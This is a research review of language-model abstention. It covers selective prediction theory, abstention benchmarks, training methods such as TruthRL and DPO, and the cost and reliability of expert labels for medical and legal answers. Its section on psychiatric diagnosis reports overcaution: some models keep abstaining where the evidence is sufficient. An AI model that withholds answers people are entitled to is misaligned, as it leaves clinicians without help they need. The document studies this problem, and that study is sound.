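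Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator avoids errors by narrowing its output, and it may end up producing only a small part of the true set. A generator's breadth is the share of the true set that it eventually outputs. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026), the original algorithm's breadth can be zero for some lists, while a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei achieves one half for every countable list. One half is the best possible guarantee because the generator is not allowed to repeat the opponent's examples, which can make up the other half.

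A model can have low breadth without low coverage. If several dosing intervals are acceptable, it can always give the same safe one and still answer every nurse. But if each question has only one right answer, such as which class of antibiotics gentamicin belongs to, a model that avoids uncertain answers has to abstain on some questions, which lowers its coverage.

How much coverage a cautious selector loses depends on what it can infer from its examples. In an invented case, the correct answers are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and each example and each correct draft is equally likely to be any of them. One selector treats every positive whole number below a correct one as correct too. Another makes no assumptions and shows only numbers that appear in the examples. The table gives the average share of correct drafts each selector shows.

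| Correct examples seen | Selector that assumes smaller numbers are correct | Selector that assumes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 9% |
| 99 | 99% | 63% |

Neither selector ever shows a wrong number, but the assumption lets the first one show ten times as many correct drafts after nine examples. The assumption would be false for real drug doses, because a dose can also be too low to treat the infection. If the correct doses ran from 20 to 100, a selector that had seen 60 would also show 5, and no correct example could reveal the mistake. The assumption replaces negative labels, and somebody with medical knowledge has to check it.

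Joshi and colleagues also study a simpler learner, which takes a majority vote among the remaining rules. They don't discuss abstention, but their work implies a similar trade-off for questions. Suppose a learner answers only when every remaining rule accepts the same answer. Otherwise, it abstains and then sees the correct answer, which eliminates at least one rule. With 1,024 rules, it never makes a mistake and abstains at most 1,023 times. For some sets of 1,024 rules, an unlucky order of questions makes it abstain at least 511 times.

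The weighted learner never abstains and makes at most 10 mistakes on any list of 1,024 rules. Under the scoring from Chow's rule, a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. With 511 abstentions, the cautious learner outscores a weighted learner that makes 10 mistakes only if each error loses more than about 50 points. That penalty would be far too high for a trivia quiz, but it may be reasonable for questions about a drug that can destroy a patient's kidneys.

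These limits are too loose to predict how a real language model would behave. If the candidate rules are all the settings of a network with a billion 32-bit parameters, the limit is 32 billion mistakes and about 2 to the power of 32 billion abstentions. A practical method would need much stronger assumptions about which answers are likely to be correct.

Negative labels can't recover all the lost coverage either. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) studies how many questions a program can answer without error if it can say "yes", "no" or "abstain". In a consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one. If such a program never errs, it must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory can settle. More labels wouldn't remove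 this limit, because it comes from what programs can compute. However, this is a worst-case result about formal mathematics, and it doesn't show how often a model would have to abstain on questions about drug doses.

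## How much do labelled dispreferred responses improve abstention?

In theory, a cautious learner needs only correct answers to learn when to abstain, so the case for labelling dispreferred responses depends on how much the labels help real models. This is hard to measure because training on dispreferred responses can lower a model's error rate either by improving its answers or by helping it recognize which answers to withhold. Only the second improves abstention, and most tests don't separate the two.

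### How well do current models abstain?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total. Some questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others lack necessary information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give a dog on 5 mg/kg. The researchers made more questions with missing information by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, with 88% accuracy on a human-annotated sample.

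Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall was nearly perfect on some questions about unknowable things, such as future events. It was almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to the 405-billion-parameter version had almost no effect on average recall.

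Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and the drop extended to mathematics and science, where they had trained most. When one of them was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its recall stayed level or fell. The models' reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but they gave a definite answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards for correct answers push models towards definite ones, which fits the argument about right-or-wrong rewards.

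Evidence from other tests is mixed on whether more reasoning helps. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that GPT 5.4 abstained less on robot-planning instructions when it used more reasoning effort. But The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes a medical test in which reasoning models held up better than ordinary ones. The test replaced the correct option in 68 questions with "None of the other answers", and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 36.8 percentage points. Choosing this option requires ruling out all the others, and extra reasoning may help with that without helping a model notice that a patient's weight is missing.

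More recent models still miss many unanswerable questions. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench QAQA*, a page on a website of benchmark results, lists recall on questions with doubtful assumptions as 66.7% for Gemini 3, 59.3% for GPT-5.2 and 55.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three figures are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the sample had only 27 such questions. On questions about social stereotypes with missing context, Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench BBQ* lists 96.1%, 84.3% and 100% for the same three models. How often a model abstains evidently depends heavily on the kind of question.

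In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, MedQAbstain, from existing multiple-choice medical questions. They removed the correct option, added "I abstain" and told the models that the decision had clinical consequences. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question, so that any answer had to be a guess.

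More abstention isn't always better, though. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) revealed the evidence in psychiatric cases a little at a time, and models that abstained more when the evidence was insufficient generally also abstained more when it was sufficient. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen-3-32B often diagnosed too early. Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer premature diagnoses but kept abstaining in many cases where the evidence was sufficient.

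The newest models do far better than a small, old one on Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, which tests diagnosis and the escalation of patients to a clinician. On 900 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 and GPT-6 Astra 68.8, a difference too small to rank them. Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, worse than the score for escalating every patient. A single score can't show whether the newer models are better at diagnosis or at escalating the right patients.

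### Separating better answers from better abstention

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, measure the two effects separately. They first match the coverage of the two systems. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so these figures don't show which model is better at abstaining.

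At a coverage of c, they split the selective risk r into

r = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D.

- **r₀** is the error rate of the original model when it answers everything.
- **A** measures better answering. It is the number of wrong answers that training made right, minus the number of right answers that it made wrong, divided by the number of answers shown.
- **D** measures better abstention. It is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong.

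In the invented hospital example, the model got 20 of 100 drafts wrong. The selector withheld 40 drafts, 17 of them wrong, and changed none. With r₀ = 0.2, c = 0.6, A = 0 and D = 17/40, the formula gives 0.333 − 0.283 = 0.05, which matches the earlier selective risk of 5%. Now suppose the hospital retrains the model, which then corrects two of its former errors and still abstains on 40 questions, 17 of which it used to get wrong. Selective risk falls to 1 in 60, or 1.7%, because the model answers better. D is unchanged because the model abstains exactly as well as the selector did.

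Zhang and colleagues applied this analysis to TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, for nine combinations. For comparison, they put a selector on each original model and set its threshold to match TruthRL's coverage.

When the selector used average token probability, only 59.5% of its abstentions fell on wrong answers, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. The figure rose to 84.6% with semantic entropy, which samples ten more answers to each question, groups those with the same meaning and gives a high confidence score when most of them agree. The selector therefore chose when to abstain about as well as TruthRL did, without learning from any labelled answers. TruthRL still had a lower selective risk because it also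 answered better. TruthRL's value of A averaged 5.1 percentage points.

If the advantage comes from better answers, a developer could train the model only to answer well and leave abstention to a selector. Zhang and colleagues call this approach TAPS. In training, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else loses 1, so the model never learns to abstain. They compared TAPS with TruthRL, R-Tuning, and UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the value of an abstention during training. The table gives selective risk averaged over the nine combinations, with coverage in each row matched to that of the method in the first column. Unlike semantic entropy, the probe learns from answers marked right or wrong.

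| Abstention training | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Training for accuracy lowered the selector's risk in 81 of 90 comparisons. The evidence that TAPS outperforms TruthRL is weaker than the averages suggest. TAPS with a probe had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons with three versions of TruthRL, each with a different reward for abstaining. Its risk was 1.5 points lower on average, but all of that advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where the difference was about 5 points. TAPS was slightly worse on the other two models. Zhang and colleagues also note that a 2023 study of ordinary classifiers similarly concluded that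 apparent gains from learning to reject can come from a stronger classifier.

TruthRL's coverage was also hard to control. If abstaining earns a reward of a, a model with probability p of being right should answer when its expected reward for answering, p − (1 − p), is larger than a, which means p > (1 + a)/2. The threshold is therefore 0% at a = −1, 5% at a = −0.9 and 50% at a = 0, so coverage should fall gradually as a rises. In practice, coverage was nearly complete at −1, dropped abruptly at −0.9 and then changed little. A hospital that wanted its model to answer 40% of questions instead of 60% couldn't rely on adjusting the reward, but with a selector it would only need to change the threshold.

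These results are evidence against using labelled errors to teach abstention during training, but not against using labels in the selector. Accuracy training often made a model's own confidence signals less useful, particularly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On TriviaQA, at R-Tuning's coverage of 74%, accuracy training raised this model's selective risk from 7.1% to 9.7% when semantic entropy was the selector. With a probe retrained on the new model's labelled answers, the risk fell from 8.2% to 6.0%. Labelled errors helped here because semantic entropy, which uses no labels, had become a worse selector.

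### Holding the answers fixed

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* separates the two effects more simply. Qwen3-14B wrote one answer to each test question, and each selector chose which of these same answers to show. Any difference in the selectors' results must therefore come from abstention.

The baseline prompted Qwen3-14B to judge whether its own answer was true, then used 500 graded answers to convert the reply into a probability. The learned selector was a copy of the same model, fine-tuned on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with each answer labelled right or wrong by exact match with a reference answer. Its replies were converted into probabilities in the same way. At a threshold of t, a right answer scored 1 − t points, a wrong answer −t, and an abstention 0. The results below are averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%. The selectors were not adjusted for NQ-Open,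 a version of the Natural Questions dataset.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | TriviaQA points per 100 questions | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open selective risk | NQ-Open points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
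| Baseline selector | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the learned selector showed more answers than the baseline, and fewer of them were wrong. It gained 1.8 points per 100 questions over the baseline (99% interval 1.0 to 2.6). Letting the baseline use the 8,000 training labels only to rescale its existing score made no difference. The labels helped the selector because it could learn more from the questions and answers than where to put the threshold.

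On NQ-Open, the learned selector ranked answers much better than the baseline did (AUROC 78.7% vs. 64.8%). It still scored worse than a system that never answers, because a positive score requires accuracy above the threshold and only 57% of the answers it showed were right. Its probabilities came from TriviaQA and were too high for these questions.

The reinforcement-learning results are harder to interpret. The researchers trained four variants, with three runs of each, to see whether changing the reward or the training schedule would help, but none produced a consistent gain. Part of the difficulty is that this kind of training compares several responses to the same question. At a threshold of 60%, a right answer earns 0.4 points and a wrong one loses 0.6, while at 90% a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. The difference is 1 point in both cases, so the comparison contains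 no information about the threshold unless at least one of the sampled responses is an abstention.

The paper acknowledges that the comparison between reinforcement learning and selectors isn't fair. Each reinforcement-learning run used 504 questions and took about two hours, while each selector used 2,000 questions and took less than 40 minutes. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's answers, so its rows in the table reflect changes in both answers and abstention.

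The automatic labels were also noisy. One person, with suggestions from ChatGPT, reviewed 150 responses and found that 40 of the 62 that exact matching had marked as errors were correct. The sample deliberately included various kinds of case, so it doesn't give an overall error rate, but it shows that many of the responses labelled as errors when training the selector may have been correct. Correcting the reviewed labels barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

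The two October studies used different baselines, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether labels improve abstention. The learned selector beat a model's single judgement of its own answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the probe and semantic entropy performed about equally well on models without accuracy training. A hospital that can generate ten extra samples per question may therefore gain less from labelled errors than one that cannot.

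### Do preference pairs add anything?

TruthRL, the probe and the learned selector all learn from single answers marked right or wrong. Neither study used preference pairs, so the results concern labelled errors rather than dispreferred responses.

For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Recall improved in most scenarios during SFT and DPO, then fell after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. However, recall on questions with missing context dropped sharply during SFT, perhaps because the training data contained few examples. The gain from DPO suggests that preference pairs can help even when nobody designed them to teach abstention. But some of the Tülu training data came from CoCoNot, which is also part of the benchmark, so the improvement may partly reflect familiar questions.

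The published figures from the arithmetic experiment by Xu and colleagues, which looks like stronger evidence, don't show whether the dispreferred responses taught the model to abstain more accurately or just more often. Selective risk was 27% after training on preference pairs and 42% after SFT on the preferred responses alone, but the model trained on pairs also answered only about half as many questions. If a selector had cut the SFT model's coverage to the same level, its selective risk could have been anywhere from 0%, with a perfect selector, to 42%, with one that withheld answers at random.

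An experiment can isolate the effect of dispreferred responses only by varying them while keeping the preferred ones fixed. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of each separately and found that the quality of the preferred responses mattered most, while that of the dispreferred ones had a fairly limited effect. They also argue that a version of DPO that draws new responses from the model during training comes close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

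*Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about which labels to collect. Its method keeps the responses that people marked as harmful and replaces the ones they preferred with several that the model generates itself. Training then widens the gap between these generated responses and the human-labelled negatives. The resulting models were less harmful than those trained with competing methods, and their responses were of comparable quality. Duan and colleagues argue that human-preferred responses are often noisy and barely better than the rejected ones, and that negative examples are cheaper to annotate.

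The two findings are compatible if the model can already write good responses, because it can then supply the preferred responses itself, and people contribute most by identifying what to avoid. A model that can't yet write good responses can learn things from better preferred responses that it wouldn't learn from bad ones.

Both studies measured general quality or harmfulness, and pairs that teach abstention work differently. The preferred response in such a pair is often a stock phrase, such as "I don't know, please ask the pharmacist", which any model can write, so improving its wording would add little. The pair is useful because it shows which questions call for abstention, and someone can learn this only by checking whether the model's answer is wrong. So even when a dispreferred response, such as an incorrect dose, adds little as text to train against, the judgement that it is wrong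 may be essential for building the pair.

### When training to refuse backfires

Dispreferred responses can also do harm, because the DPO loss can fall even while both responses in a pair become less likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so some other response then becomes more likely.

Suppose a nurse asks for a dose but leaves out the patient's kidney function. The model has a 40% chance of referring the nurse to the pharmacist, a 40% chance of replying "I don't know" and a 20% chance of naming a dose. A pharmacist has labelled the referral as better than "I don't know". After training on this pair, the probabilities are 30%, 3% and 67%. With β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.58, because the referral is now ten times as likely as "I don't know". Yet the model is also more than three times as likely as before to name a dose, which neither response in the pair did.

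Training a model on preference pairs can make the preferred response less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In a simple case, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

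"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" traces the loss of refusals to pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly. It scores each pair by summing the hidden states over the tokens of each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the preferred response's sum. When the score is high, lowering the probability of the dispreferred response tends to lower that of the preferred one too. Removing high-scoring pairs before training largely prevented the loss of refusals.

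This complicates the advice to use "hard" dispreferred responses, which score almost as high as the preferred one. Two responses can have similar reward scores but very different hidden states, so a hard pair doesn't necessarily cause displacement. But two ways of declining the same question are likely to have both similar scores and similar hidden states. A hospital that wants to teach a model to abstain would probably do better to pair a referral with a wrong dose than with a clumsier referral. The experiments used harmful requests, and whether displacement is as severe for factual questions remains to be tested.

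### Usefulness and need

An experiment that finds a model abstains better with dispreferred responses than without them shows that they are useful, but not that they are necessary, because other methods might work as well. Semantic entropy already shows that they aren't always necessary on factual questions. It used no labelled answers, yet at equal coverage it gave the original models a lower average selective risk than R-Tuning or UCPO achieved through training.

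Even this counterexample involved some negative labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had been through several rounds of DPO before the experiment, so dispreferred responses had already shaped the model, although probably few of them concerned drug doses. The experiment needed no labels to set a fixed coverage, but it would have needed a graded sample to guarantee a limit on the error rate.

A direct test of whether labelled dispreferred responses are needed would train two copies of a model on the same questions and preferred responses, add dispreferred responses for only one copy, and compare D at equal coverage. None of these studies does that. The result would probably depend on the kind of error. Semantic entropy detects errors that vary between samples, but it assigns high confidence to a mistake that the model repeats every time, like the 100 unanimous wrong answers that Wang and colleagues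 found on MedQA. A pharmacist's label will reveal a repeated mistake, such as the same wrong dose of gentamicin, that more sampling would miss.

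## What do expert labels cost in specialist fields, and can they be trusted?

A pharmacist who labels a model's answers can expose a mistake that the model repeats every time, but hospital records and textbooks contain few wrong answers marked as wrong. Similarly, statutes and judgments don't list the ways a chatbot might misstate them. To get labelled errors, somebody has to collect a model's answers and find an expert to label them.

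### Why negative labels are scarce

Bad answers in specialist fields are often hard to recognize. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical questions, compared the judgments of two groups of physicians. When the groups agreed only weakly, the response was often broadly plausible but omitted emergency thresholds, limits on medication or follow-up plans. For example, an answer about gentamicin might give the right first dose but leave out when to measure the blood level, and most people would not notice the omission.

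Privacy rules make it harder to share the cases that experts would need to read. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, used 736 real cases from 168 patients to test a system that writes clinical notes. They first had to remove identifying details through automated searches and manual review. They also added 87 synthetic cases because the real ones included too few of some situations, such as serious mental illness.

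Each new model makes new errors. Shah and colleagues tested seven versions of their system and argue that physicians can't review every output again after each change to the model or its prompt.

Hospitals also have to compete with AI companies for experts. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that startups hire doctors and lawyers to grade models' answers. One startup, Handshake, has nearly $1 billion in annualized revenue from AI training, up from $550 million.

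### Three collections of labels

The largest of three recent collections comes from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians evaluate models' answers. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 pairwise votes from more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians chose the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, where a negative score means a clinically meaningful failure.

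A much smaller team worked on Islamic ethics and jurisprudence, another field in which few people can judge an answer. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven scholars spent about a year writing questions and marking models' responses as great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept a question only if at least one response was unacceptable, then wrote, edited or approved a good response to it. Pairing the good responses with unacceptable ones produced 5,386 preference pairs on 2,243 prompts. Another 303 prompts had good responses but yielded no pairs, because nobody had explicitly marked a response to them as unacceptable.

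In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They gave four models each question with six different sets of legal passages, three of which lacked the passage needed to answer it. This produced 2,400 responses and 3,600 comparisons, of which 1,220 became preference pairs after the researchers discarded ties. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the responses instead of lawyers, using the experts' reference answers. The researchers call for legal experts to check its work.

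The scholars' data come close to providing the missing test of whether dispreferred responses add anything to preferred ones. Sencar and colleagues trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model: one without the new data, one with the good responses, and one with both the good responses and the preference pairs. In blind comparisons of the first two, the three senior scholars preferred the version trained on good responses in 51.3% of judgments and the version without new data in 14.4%. Adding the pairs made much less difference. The scholars preferred the version with pairs in 28.0% of judgments and the version with good responses alone in 20.9%, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.166).

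This result doesn't show that dispreferred responses are useless for abstention, because the scholars judged overall quality and all three versions had also trained on about 190,000 other preference pairs. The benefit of the good responses is uncertain too, because they made the model's answers more than twice as long, and longer answers tended to win.

### How far do experts agree?

Researchers often measure agreement with kappa (κ), which is 0 if people agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. The three senior scholars had themselves designed the framework for judging answers, yet their κ was only 0.14. It fell to 0.04 when they compared the two versions trained on their data, whose answers were often of similar quality. Each scholar separately favoured the new versions over the original, so the overall ranking is more reliable than any single label.

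Doctors also disagree often. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether a model's response met a stated criterion. On MOOVE, agreement was moderate for harmlessness and lower for accuracy and the handling of uncertainty, the two judgments that matter most for deciding when a model should have abstained.

More specific instructions may improve agreement. In *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had licensed physicians check each response against a detailed list of requirements for that question, and reached a κ of 0.88. But lists that clinicians wrote themselves often ranked the same notes differently. In later tests, Shah and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' lists, so the lists put roughly 70% of pairs of notes in the same order. Most notes in these tests scored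 near the maximum, so their scores differed little.

The legal labels look more consistent, but they all came from language models. Labels from four models matched almost perfectly on whether a response attempted an answer (κ = 0.998) and fairly well on whether it was correct (0.77). Agreement was much lower on whether the passages supported the response (0.38), partly because most responses fell into one category. Using the other models' labels would have reversed only 1.2% of the preference pairs. The models may all make the same legal errors, though, so their agreement can't replace a lawyer's judgment.

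Even rare labelling mistakes matter when a hospital wants a strict limit on errors. If a pharmacist wrongly marks 1% of good answers as errors, a perfect system has only a 5% chance of passing the check that requires 299 answers with no marked errors. If the pharmacist misses half of the real errors, a system with a 2% error rate appears to have a 1% error rate.

A common precaution is to have more than one expert mark each answer. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) used two physicians per question for most of its 3,800 questions, and a third when the two disagreed. Each of the nine main physicians marked answers to 1,000 questions.

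### What would a hospital pay?

Published figures on time and pay vary widely. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, the plan allowed 30 minutes to create a case and 15 minutes for each of two physicians to review it. Physicians were paid about 860,000 yen for the 80 cases, or roughly 10,750 yen per planned hour. The project spent only $60 on commercial models. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), people spent 218 hours marking passages in counselling responses in detail, which cost $10,528, or about $48 an hour. Shah and colleagues valued clinicians' time at $100 an hour and estimated that one accepted list of scoring criteria, which took 17.7 minutes, cost $29.50. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI, posted jobs paying from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts.

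Suppose the hospital wants to train a selector on graded answers to dosing questions. The budget rests on four assumptions.

- **Answers:** 1,000. This was about enough for the selectors that Kapoor and colleagues trained on general questions to beat scores that need no labels.
- **Time:** 15 minutes to check one answer, as in the plan for *JHealthBench-L*.
- **Pay:** $100 an hour.
- **Readers:** two pharmacists for every answer, and a third for the 22.5% on which they disagree. The percentage comes from the HealthBench physicians.

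One pharmacist's reading costs

1,000 answers × 0.25 hours × $100 = $25,000.

The second pharmacist doubles the cost to $50,000. The third reads 225 answers and adds $5,625, for a total of $55,625. The work takes 556 hours, or about 14 weeks for one person full-time. If each answer took only 3 minutes to check, the total would fall to $11,125. Neither total includes the cost of recruiting and training the pharmacists.

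Each labelled error costs more as models improve, because fewer of the responses that experts check are wrong. At an error rate of 10%, the hospital gets about 100 labelled errors for its $55,625, or $556 each. At 1%, it gets about 10, at more than $5,500 each. The cost also varies by specialty, because error rates do. On MOOVE, clinicians found a failure of harmlessness or accuracy in 38.2% of 1,360 responses about pathology, but in only about one of 218 responses about endocrinology.

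Experts can find errors faster by writing questions that they expect a model to get wrong, as the Islamic scholars did. But the model will get a larger share of these questions wrong than ordinary ones, so the hospital can't use them to estimate how often nurses will see a wrong dose. That estimate requires a random sample of answers to ordinary questions. On the same assumptions, grading 299 of those answers costs about $16,600, and the hospital has to repeat the grading whenever it replaces the model.

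### A preference is not a safety judgment

A clinician may prefer an answer because it is safer, or because it is clearer, longer or better organized. In MOOVE, the same clinicians voted on the answers and rated them, so their votes can be compared with their safety ratings. Elhassan and colleagues calculated two measures for each safety criterion, using the 5,168 votes that had the necessary ratings. The Safety Contradiction Rate is the share of votes in which the clinician scored the chosen answer lower than the other answer. The Safety Non-Informativeness Rate is the share in which the clinician scored the chosen answer no higher than the other, so it also includes ties.

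| Criterion | Chosen answer scored lower (contradiction) | Scores tied | Chosen answer scored no higher (non-informativeness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 39.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 45.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 41.5% |

In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of these criteria, but clinicians rarely chose an answer they considered less safe. Ties are much more common, and the two measures don't distinguish harmless ties from harmful ones. A vote based on style is harmless if both answers scored +2, but if both scored −2, it makes a dangerous answer the preferred response in a preference pair.

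The gap between preference and safety is larger when whole models are ranked. GPT-OSS-120B, the model clinicians preferred most, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the 12 models with published results, the correlation between preference and the harmlessness failure rate is about −0.06, so preference barely predicts this kind of failure. (A figure in the paper gives −0.61, which doesn't match these results.) But clinicians judged the models on different mixtures of cases, so the failure rates can't be used to determine which model is safest.

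Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features of the answers predicted the votes, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, slightly more than the 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness. All the features together scored 0.731, so the predictive power of the two groups overlaps considerably. The researchers treat completeness as a surface feature, which is debatable in medicine because an answer that leaves out a warning about kidney function is unsafe as well as incomplete.

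Whether an answer refused or referred the case to someone else barely predicted how clinicians voted (0.0002), so the votes give no sign that clinicians disfavoured cautious answers. But cautious answers were rare. Refusals made up about 1.5% of responses in each question-length group, and safe abstentions at most 0.16%. Even if clinicians had voted against every refusal, refusals would have explained few of the votes. The data can't show how clinicians would choose between a confidently stated dose and a well-worded referral to the pharmacist.

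The models also did not abstain more often on harder questions. The harmlessness failure rate was 22.0% on shorter questions and 36.9% on longer ones, while abstention fell from 0.16% to zero.

Votes like these are poorly suited to training abstention. Suppose a nurse leaves out a patient's kidney function when asking about a drug, and two models each name a dose. The clinician must pick one and chooses the clearer answer. Training on this pair makes the model more likely to write a clear dose when it should ask for the missing information. More votes on such pairs would strengthen the effect.

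One remedy is to include an abstention among the answers clinicians choose from. Another is to let them reject both answers. The scholars who compared the trained versions of the Islamic-ethics model could reject both, and did so in 14% to 19% of their judgments. Elhassan and colleagues instead reverse a vote if the clinician gave the losing answer a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy. This corrects votes that contradict the scores but leaves the much more common ties unchanged.

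### Putting abstention first

Another approach derives preferences from separate judgments, taken in a fixed order of importance. Geng and colleagues first compare the number of safety violations in two responses, then their medical quality, and finally extras such as empathy. A polished answer with one violation therefore ranks below a clumsy answer with none. But if both answers contain one violation, the rule compares their medical quality and still labels an unsafe answer as preferred.

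Franzone and colleagues avoid this problem in their legal data. When the passages given to the model don't contain the answer, they compare responses only on whether they abstain. They prefer an abstention to an attempted answer, however well written the answer is. If both responses attempt an answer, they discard the comparison so that neither unsupported answer becomes a preferred response.

The rule is less cautious when the passages contain the answer. It then ranks any attempt above an abstention before checking whether the attempt is supported or correct, so a wrong answer can rank above "I don't know". In a hospital, a wrong gentamicin dose would rank above a referral whenever the model had been given the right guideline. The order that Xu and colleagues used for arithmetic would suit a hospital better, because it ranks a correct answer first, a refusal second and a wrong answer last.

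Most of the legal pairs don't require much legal judgment.

| What decided the preference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Answering was better than abstaining | 610 |
| Abstaining was better than answering | 347 |
| Support from the passages | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

In the first two groups, which make up 78% of the pairs, the preference depends on whether the needed passage was present, which the researchers knew because they had removed the passages themselves. Cases of missing information are therefore cheap to label, but only 56 pairs show the difference between correct and incorrect law.

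Length can also become a misleading cue. In pairs where abstention was better, the abstentions averaged about 12 tokens and the attempted answers 104. Franzone and colleagues had a model rewrite short responses to bring the lengths closer. They tested how often Ministral-8B, an open-weight model, gave the preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one. Its accuracy was 59.3% before training, 66.0% after training on the original legal pairs combined with general ones, and 84.9% with the rewritten legal pairs.

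Franzone and colleagues also compared DPO with SFT on the same data, using only the preferred responses for SFT. On the legal test pairs, accuracy was 56.4% before training, 58.3% after SFT and 91.7% after DPO. Dispreferred responses helped here, unlike in the study of Islamic ethics. But DPO directly trains a model to widen the gap in probability between preferred and dispreferred responses, which is what this test measures. They didn't test whether the trained models wrote better answers or abstained at the right times.

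### Votes, marks and corrections

A hospital can ask a pharmacist to choose the better of two answers, mark an answer acceptable or unacceptable, or write a correction. The estimates below use the times in the plan for *JHealthBench-L*, 15 minutes to check an answer and 30 minutes to write a new one, and assume pay of $100 an hour.

| Label | Time | Cost | What the hospital learns | What it doesn't learn |
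|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote between two answers | 30 minutes | $50 | Which answer is better | Whether either is safe to show |
| Mark on one answer | 15 minutes | $25 | Whether the answer is safe to show | What a better answer would be |
| Mark and written correction | 45 minutes | $75 | Whether the answer is safe to show, and a good response to the question | Whether other answers are also acceptable |

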